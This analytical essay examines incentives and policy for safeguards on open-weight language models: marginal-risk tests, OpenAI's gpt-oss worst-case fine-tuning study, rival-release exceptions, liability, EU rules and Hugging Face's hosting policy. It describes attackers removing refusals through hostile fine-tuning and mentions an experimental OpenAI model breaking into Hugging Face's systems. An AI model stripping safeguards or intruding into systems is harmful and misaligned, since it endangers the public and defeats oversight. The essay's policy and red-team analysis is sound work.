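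When misusers don't know which models lack a safeguard, it is also useful for several developers to adopt it even if others refuse. Suppose there are five well-known models of equal ability, and a misuser tries two at random before giving up. If only one model is safeguarded, the misuser always succeeds, because at least one of the two will be unsafeguarded. With two safeguarded models, the misuser fails 10 per cent of the time, with three 30 per cent and with four 60 per cent, so each new adopter adds more protection than the previous one. But a single forum post naming an unsafeguarded model would remove most of this protection.

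## How do rival releases enter a developer's own safety decision?

A rival's release can weaken a developer's reasons for using a safeguard even if no user switches models. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have both judged open-weight releases partly by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible. If H is the expected harm from misuse, then

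marginal risk = H(existing models plus the new one) − H(existing models)

Suppose again that 100 people attempt an attack, and that one would succeed without useful help from AI and five with the leading open-weight model. The developer that first publishes that model without a safeguard adds four successful attacks. If Alibaba then publishes an equally helpful Qwen, it adds none, because the attackers already have the other model. A biology filter that would have prevented four attacks if applied to the first model prevents none when applied to Qwen, but it still uses as much of Alibaba's computing and withholds as much knowledge from the vaccine laboratory. Alibaba could therefore reasonably drop the filter even if it hadn't lost any customers.

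### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the 120B model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, this means giving a novice enough help to create a known threat. The second, according to OpenAI's model card, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Rivals' releases largely determine the answer to the second question but don't affect the answer to the first.

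Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out by acting as the attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, with little effect on its abilities, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in each field. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

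The fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the others on biology as follows:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | one point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | lower | no clear difference from any of the three |
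| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | lower | clearly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | about equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

These comparisons probably overstate what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, most of which had no browsing tool. When they tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, another open model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

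The exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where even the released model beat its open rivals. Experts based the questions on procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, so models could not have memorised the answers. gpt-oss had its clearest lead on this test, which is a reason to be cautious about the ties on the others. However, the test had only 52 questions, and finding the error in a protocol is only a proxy for helping with an attack.

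Fine-tuning gpt-oss made little difference to its cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Without hints, every model failed every exercise on simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones.

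OpenAI filtered the biology data used to train gpt-oss, cutting several datasets roughly in half. This was a milder measure than the near-complete removal O'Brien and colleagues tried. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without this reduction. The filter therefore seems to have contributed little to the case for release, which rested mainly on how capable the model was and what else people could already download.

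OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model added little risk beyond existing technology, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They explain that OpenAI gave this marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about an open model after releasing it. But that could also justify giving more weight to absolute risk, since a mistake about absolute risk would be permanent too.

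### Inkling and the models around it

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company concluded that the model did not provide material uplift beyond what was already available among open-weight models. The company had tested Inkling itself, arranged for four outside organisations to test it, and fine-tuned it to look for worst-case capabilities.

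Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab gave a longer explanation in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which calls a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its customisability or its accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

Two models with the same test score may not be equally useful to an attacker. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and needs at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory even in compressed form, whereas gpt-oss-120b runs on one 80-gigabyte GPU. If someone fitted Inkling's knowledge into a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, far more people could run it privately, but a comparison of test scores alone would show no added risk.

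Inkling's general scores make the company's conclusion about biology and cybersecurity plausible. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7 per cent without tools, compared with 40.1 per cent for Zhipu's GLM 5.2. But the model card does not include the scores behind the conclusion.

The card does include scores for resisting harmful requests. On the adversarial part of a test called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36 per cent. Anyone can remove refusals from either model, so Inkling would probably have passed the marginal-risk test even with refusals as weak as DeepSeek's. The marginal-risk test therefore gave Thinking Machines Lab little reason to make refusals stronger, though it had other reasons, such as the needs of businesses whose customers use its model.

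### A rule with an exception for rivals

Some safety rules refer to rivals explicitly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy also covers releases of weights. But if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that field. ("Critical" is the level above High.) It can do so only if it

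- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's announcement that it "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI followed that sentence with most of the conditions for making an adjustment, and these constrain the company. It must point to a release that has already happened, so it cannot relax a safeguard because a rival is about to publish something. Publicly acknowledging the adjustment would also give critics a chance to object.

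Still, the conditions allow a developer to weaken its safeguards considerably. The requirement about overall risk is itself a marginal-risk test, and once a dangerous model is available to everyone, a slightly weaker safeguard on another model may add little risk. The requirement to stay "more protective" is easy to meet if the rival has almost no protection. Suppose OpenAI planned a safeguard that withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, and a rival released a comparable model whose safeguard failed after 100. OpenAI could then meet this requirement with a safeguard that lasted 200 steps.

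Anyone can test a model whose weights are published, so OpenAI could confirm a rival's lack of safeguards most easily if the rival's model were open-weight. An open-weight developer that skips a safeguard might therefore give OpenAI grounds to relax its rules for closed models too.

The exception cannot start a race to the bottom by itself, because a developer that uses it always keeps stronger safeguards than the rival it cites. However, the lowest level of protection falls whenever someone without such a rule publishes a capable model with weaker safeguards, and a later, more careful release doesn't raise it again.

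When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides in an ordinary review whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not specify how much this risk counts. Its promise to acknowledge changes publicly applies only to the exception, so the group could give some weight to a rival's release without outsiders learning of it.

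OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The existing version was still in use on 1 September, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its closed model Astra was the first to reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the new version will keep the exception.

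OpenAI's actions in the meantime suggest more caution than the exception requires. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow its releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, although this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. These decisions followed security incidents and concerned models that OpenAI runs itself, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat an open-weight release.

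### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any one of them being a clear jump. Suppose developers publish a model only if its dangerous capability, C, exceeds that of the best available open model by no more than a small margin, δ. Each release then becomes the standard for the next, and after n releases

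C_n ≤ C_0 + n · δ

If δ is 4 points (about gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests) and serious danger begins 20 points above today's best open model, the fifth release can reach that level even if every developer follows the rule. With a new release every two months, that would take ten months.

The same thing can happen with expected attacks. Eight releases might each raise an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, taking it from 1 to 5 per cent in total. With 100 attackers, each developer would correctly report that its model added half an expected successful attack, and together they would add four. Here the marginal figures are accurate and add up to the right total, but each developer checks only its own figure against what it considers tolerable, and nobody checks the total.

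The attacks attributed to each release sometimes do not sum to the total. If two developers publish equally helpful models in the same week, either model would still have been available to attackers without the other. Each developer can later claim that its own release made no difference, although the two together added four attacks.

The test is also much easier for followers to pass than for leaders. Only a model that goes beyond the others has any marginal risk, so a developer slightly behind the leader can skip a safeguard and still pass. The top open-weight models are often nearly tied, so many developers are in that position. A leader that uses a safeguard may have to reconsider it a few months later, when a follower without one catches up.

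Imprecise tests make small increases in capability harder to notice. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their results were uncertain by several percentage points. If a test cannot detect a difference of less than 4 points, a developer could publish a model that is 3 points more capable and honestly report finding no difference. The next developer would start from the higher level.

The models that developers compare their own against have improved. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 in August 2025. Less than a year later, Inkling's model card listed Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which scored 29.4 and 35.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. Inkling was level with K2.5 and clearly behind K2.6. These scores measure general ability, so they don't show how much more dangerous open models became over that period.

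More capable models don't always cause more harm, because defences can improve too. If software companies fix flaws faster than new models help attackers find them, total harm could fall even as developers keep releasing models. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that its approach works only if defences improve as quickly as models. That seems more achievable in cybersecurity than in biology.

### Why compare with rivals at all?

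Suppose a developer has a model that is no more useful to attackers than last year's Qwen. Filtering it heavily would deprive a vaccine laboratory of a model that knows virology, and keeping the weights private would deprive an accounting firm of one it could run on its own machines. Neither safeguard would make anyone safer, because attackers could use Qwen instead. A rule that ignored existing models could cause such losses with every later release.

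Withholding open models also has wider drawbacks. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without strong open models, expertise in training and deploying AI could concentrate in a few laboratories, and other people would be less able to understand or govern the technology. Outside researchers also used open weights to discover how easily a model's refusals can be removed.

This defence is convincing when attackers can obtain and use the existing model just as easily, but weaker when the existing model is closed. An attacker may be able to trick o3 into helping, but OpenAI still controls access to it, so an open model with the same ability would add risk. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against other open models, so it did not rely on this comparison alone.

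The defence that holding a model back would protect nobody also applies only if the model adds no risk beyond that of existing models, whereas each release in the ratchet adds a little. On SecureBio's tests, for example, gpt-oss scored a few points higher than DeepSeek R1. A developer can argue that the benefits of such a release outweigh the small extra risk, and may well be right. But that is a different argument, and a developer that repeats it for every release needs to consider the combined risk.

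### What would stop the ratchet?

A fixed baseline would stop the standard from moving with each release. OpenAI's High threshold for biology already uses one, comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses the same date. Five small gains in capability that together reach this threshold count as much as one large gain. Gpt-oss had to pass this test as well as the comparison with rivals.

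OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no such date and refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger attacks. If a rival's open model had already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that its model had not removed one. Adding a date would prevent this argument. OpenAI would also have to remove the exception for rivals, because otherwise a rival's release could still lower the safeguards OpenAI requires above a fixed threshold.

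Once rivals' open models have passed a fixed baseline, a developer that keeps to it must either build a safeguard that withstands tampering or keep its weights private, even though attackers could already download an equivalent model. Wallace and colleagues consider it possible that even small open models will reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest that releasing models safely will then probably require new approaches, such as ways to prevent users from fine-tuning models for certain tasks. A developer that kept to a fixed baseline would have a strong reason to invest in such methods, while one that considered only the marginal risk of its release might never need them.

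Developers could instead limit the cumulative advance since a chosen date. With a limit of 10 points and steps of 4, the first two releases would be acceptable and the third would not. A model that only matched an existing one would not count toward the limit, so the rule would not block harmless follow-on releases. But developers would have a reason to publish quickly, before others used up the remaining points. A developer that ignored the limit could use them all, putting those who had waited at a disadvantage.

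A single developer could at least compare each new model with both current open models and those from two years earlier. This would take fairly little work, because the old weights are still available and the developer could run the same tests on them. The comparison would reveal a series of small increases in risk, but it would not stop rivals from releasing models that add to it.

A rule that allowed no advance would require much more precise tests. A developer would need about 4,800 questions to distinguish two models that score around 50 per cent and differ by 2 points, if the models' errors were unrelated. Testing both models on the same questions would reduce that number somewhat, but experts would still have to write far more than the 52 questions that OpenAI used for unpublished protocols. The rule would also stop open-weight models from improving in subjects where useful and dangerous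 knowledge overlap.

Any shared limit needs a measure that developers accept. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. OpenAI presents this as a way to protect more cautious developers from a competitive disadvantage. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also a general measure, so a model could contain more knowledge about pathogens than any earlier open model without crossing such a threshold.

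## What could make a safeguard pay, or make it common to all?

Common standards would protect a cautious developer by placing the same burden on its rivals. A developer might also adopt a safeguard without a standard if the burden were small or if customers or courts rewarded the safeguard. Some of these remedies would only stop the developer from losing users, while others would also make it harder for people who want to misuse a model to find an unprotected one.

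### Making the safeguard cheaper

In the earlier illustrative example with two equal developers, a lone adopter lost 12 points of market share at x = 0.5, which was more than its private benefit of 5. With a tax as small as that of the stricter biology filter, it would lose only about 4 points. A developer would then gain by adopting whatever its rival did, so it would not need to wait for anyone else.

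If a trusted body published a tested data filter, a small company could skip the laborious work of designing and checking one for every major language. Running the filter takes little computing. If the body also published a large collection of filtered web text, companies that train on public data would get the safeguard by default. But the filter would still remove virology that the vaccine laboratory needs, and anyone could study it to learn what it misses.

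Companies that oppose restrictions on open models have asked for something similar. In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, July 2026), they urge policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They want these mainly to widen access to AI, but the request would also cover a data filter and a standard test of tamper resistance.

Research can further reduce the capability lost to safeguards, as it did when better settings roughly halved Booster's loss. A developer that funds this research bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy any published result, so there is a good case for public funding. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call for more targeted investment. They accept that critics have found current methods either harmful to useful capabilities or easy to circumvent, but think it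 is far too early to dismiss these methods. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Both are opinion pieces, and neither shows how much capability a given amount of funding would save.

A developer can also limit the safeguard to one dangerous domain that few customers need, such as hazardous biology rather than cybersecurity. A filter much narrower than a whole domain may not last.

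### What buyers ask for

A congressional report of November 2026 examined why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the report's three case studies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three said they choose models for performance, cost, latency (how quickly a model responds) and flexibility, a list that does not include safeguards in the weights.

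In the report, DoorDash says it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. A company that takes these precautions gains little from a tamper-resistant safeguard, which restrains people who hold the weights and want to misuse them. But flexibility matters a good deal to these buyers. Anysphere built its own coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and would presumably have chosen a different model if a safeguard had prevented fine-tuning. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the limits of proprietary ones.

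Three technology companies are a small sample, and the report was about dependence on China rather than safeguards. A bank or hospital might answer differently. Still, price alone could outweigh a mild preference for safety. Uren says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies pay for online access. A filtered model has an advantage here because it costs no more to run than an unfiltered one of the same size.

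A government could create demand by refusing to buy models without a safeguard. Suppose a share q of the market will accept only safeguarded models. A lone adopter gets all of q, plus its usual share s of the remaining customers. It therefore keeps half the market when

q + (1 − q) · s = 50 per cent

With a loss like the biology filter's, s is about 46 per cent, so q has to be about 8 per cent. At x = 0.5, q has to be about 20 per cent, and with a loss like TAR's, about 43 per cent. If q is any larger, the rival also does better by adopting. Governments and their contractors could easily make up 8 per cent of the market, but are much less likely to make up 43 per cent. A purchasing rule could therefore spread a safeguard with a small loss, but probably not one with a loss as large as TAR's. The rule would also have to specify a test that includes hostile fine-tuning, since otherwise suppliers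 could satisfy it with ordinary refusals.

Reputation seems to have been a weak incentive so far. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Alibaba's Qwen nevertheless remained the most popular model family for building derivatives.

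A serious attack might change that. Özcan and colleagues warn that one major misuse could turn public opinion against openness altogether. But careful developers would suffer along with careless ones, unless investigators could show which model the attackers had used. Avoiding this backlash is therefore mostly a shared benefit (S in the earlier notation) and gives a developer little reason to act alone.

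### Could developers be liable?

Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer may fall short of this standard, and become liable, if malicious users can easily customise its model to cause critical harm. They make this argument in one paragraph of their introduction and name no court case, so it is best read as a reason to expect lawsuits, not as a description of settled law.

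American courts sometimes assess a precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a filter would cost a developer $2 million in computing and lost business, and an attack would cause $10 billion in damage. By this test, the developer should use the filter if it would lower the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 5,000.

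The developer could make the marginal-risk argument that a filter would have prevented nothing because comparable models lacked one. Courts might not accept this, but if they did, the threat of liability would be weakest in a market full of unprotected models, where a lone adopter most needs help.

Liability could become a stronger incentive to adopt a safeguard as more developers adopt it. When nobody filters training data, a developer can plausibly say that filtering is experimental. Once five of six leading developers filter at little cost, the sixth will find that claim harder to defend. Its legal risk would then offset some of the benefit of the users it gains by not filtering.

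The threat of lawsuits could also lead a developer to keep its weights private, and the accounting firm would then lose a model it can run on its own machines. Small developers with few assets might ignore the threat, because they could not pay a large award anyway.

### Duties that apply to every developer

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on willing developers and their less willing rivals. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but the duties on general-purpose models already apply.

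The Act treats open-source models more leniently in some respects, but not if it classes them as posing systemic risk. Providers of those models must assess and reduce the risk even if they publish the weights. This comes close to requiring a safeguard from every leading developer, but the Act leaves the method open. Developers will have no legal reason to go beyond refusal training if the Commission accepts it as enough, but pretraining filters will become much more attractive if the Commission asks how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, too short to show which approach it will take.

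The training summaries could help developers check one another, though probably not much. A summary might list web pages as a source without showing whether someone removed the pages on hazardous biology.

California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply. The law makes it easier to hold developers to their promises, but each developer still chooses its own safeguards. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that U.S. Senator Mark Warner called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models.

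### The July 2026 letter

The companies' open letter responded to a different idea, restricting open-weight models altogether. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. The letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. It had 77 a few days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and Microsoft lists more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined after publication. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

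The signatories argue that open weights let schools, factories and start-ups use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let outsiders find and fix flaws. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

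Hugging Face had recently been in that position. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into its systems in July 2026, the company first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model. The case shows that a safeguard can hinder a defender during an emergency. A tamper-resistant safeguard could be worse, because a defender can remove ordinary refusals from an open-weight model in minutes but cannot quickly restore knowledge that a filter has taken out.

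Special access for trusted researchers would solve part of this problem. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer it for defensive work but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the broader claim that open models give defenders an "asymmetric advantage" because there may be far more people protecting systems than attacking them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. This is plausible for software, where one person's fix can protect millions of users. But a fix protects only those who install it, and an attacker needs just one unpatched system.

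Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July. He said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

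Amodei did not accept that wide access necessarily favours defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. He wanted testing to settle such questions. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

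The two arguments conflict less than they seem to if the safeguard covers only biology. The letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, and a biology filter would not have stopped Hugging Face from analysing malicious code. The signatories also oppose prohibition, not safeguards as such. OpenAI signed the letter a year after publishing a model whose biology data it had filtered. The signatories' objection is much stronger against a cybersecurity filter, or against a lock on all fine-tuning, which would take away the control over models that they value.

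Mandatory testing would remove much of a cautious developer's disadvantage, because a rival could not skip the safeguard and release a dangerous model. But testers would have to fine-tune each open-weight model as an attacker might.

### Pledges that depend on others

Developers could try to reach the same result without a law by promising to adopt a safeguard only if their rivals do. Suppose the two developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma can each sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign. If the rival refuses, signing leaves a developer no worse off, because neither has to adopt. If the rival signs, signing raises the developer's payoff from 50 to 60. A developer can no longer get 62 by refusing while its rival adopts, because the rival will not adopt alone.

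A larger group of developers has to decide how many signatures are enough. If all six in the earlier example must sign, any one of them can block the agreement. If five are enough, the sixth can stay out and win 24.8 per cent of the market. Each of the five would then have 15 per cent instead of 16.7, losing about a tenth of its users, whereas a developer that adopts the safeguard alone would lose 35 per cent. However, misusers could still download the sixth developer's model.

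A pledge also requires a way to catch developers who break it. Developers can test a rival's safeguard once the weights are published, but only an independent tester with earlier access could find a problem before release.

### Rules of the hosting platforms

Most of these developers distribute their models through Hugging Face, so its rules could apply to many of them at once. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the terms, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can remove content and suspend accounts. It can also act case by case against material that breaks no specific rule, although ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this sets out no criteria.

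Hugging Face's policy does not clearly cover a model modified only to remove its refusals, and enforcement looks inconsistent. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another GLM-5.3 without refusals, which was available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Other accounts offered models described as built for offensive security. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

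The company has had similar trouble with sexual deepfakes, which its policy plainly forbids without the consent of the person shown. It removed some deepfake tools after journalists reported on them, but many others remained in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. If Hugging Face struggles to enforce a rule about files whose names often reveal their purpose, it would probably find it harder to judge whether a new model's biology filter works. It could instead require developers to submit results from an independent test.

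Users can also move banned models to another platform. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people after payment companies pressed it to change its rules. Users organised to save the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. Language models also spread across platforms. 10a Labs found that 43 per cent of applications built around altered models mentioned Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, in their documentation, while only 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

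Taking down models stripped of their safeguards can still have some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, distinguishes between a determined criminal being able to strip a model and someone offering stripped models to everyone. Removing the most convenient copies would mainly hinder casual misusers. A rule for developers might achieve more, because a company like Alibaba wants its official release to be where customers look for it and can't rely on anonymous copies to reach them.

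Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion may make a stricter rule less likely. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia committed in a regulatory filing to let users keep uploading and downloading models of their choosing, consistent with the platform's existing practices. Hugging Face could still enforce its current policy under that commitment, but excluding models that lack a new safeguard would be awkward. Nvidia also publishes its own models, so rivals would suspect that any such rule favoured Nvidia's models. The US Department of Justice has asked how the deal would affect competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*.

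The purchase should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. Until then, Hugging Face remains a separate company. Huang resigned in November, and Pragya reports in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* that his departure raised doubts about whether Nvidia would keep its strategy on open models.

### Reaching developers abroad

National measures leave out much of this market. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, Chinese laboratories' models handled 73 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter and American ones 19 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. The American figure includes closed models, so the Chinese share of open-weight use there was probably higher. An American law that bound only American developers would not cover the models that handle most of OpenRouter's tokens.

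The remedies differ in what it would take for them to affect a developer in another country:

| Measure | It affects a foreign developer if |
|---|---|
| Free filters and published research | the developer chooses to use them |
| Buyers' requirements | it wants those buyers' business |
| Liability | a court can hear the case and reach its assets |
| EU AI Act | it offers its model in the EU and the Commission can enforce a fine |
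| Hosting rules | it needs that platform to find users |
| Conditional pledge | it signs |

The EU's rules apply to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Alibaba, which sells cloud services internationally, has more to lose from a fine than a start-up with no customers or property in Europe. A start-up could also say its model is not for European use, but copies would still reach Europe.

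Restricting which models businesses may use would affect foreign developers through their customers. As Amodei says, this would not stop misusers, but it could help a cautious developer commercially if the rule were based on safeguards rather than nationality. An American firm considering an unfiltered Chinese model would have to choose a safeguarded one, and a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to add the safeguard. The American debate in 2026 was mostly about other grounds for restriction, such as national security and whether Chinese companies had improperly used American models' outputs for training. Shepard and Eastland report that China threatened to retaliate against penalties on its AI companies.

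Amodei also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, partly because they would slow the training of capable models where American law doesn't apply. If the limits worked, they would keep an American developer's safeguarded model ahead of every unprotected one for longer, but they would not make Chinese developers adopt safeguards. They also would not affect models already in circulation. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

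Only an international agreement would require the same safeguard of developers in both countries. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's support. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because they would endanger China too. An agreement limited to biology would also require relatively little of developers in either country.
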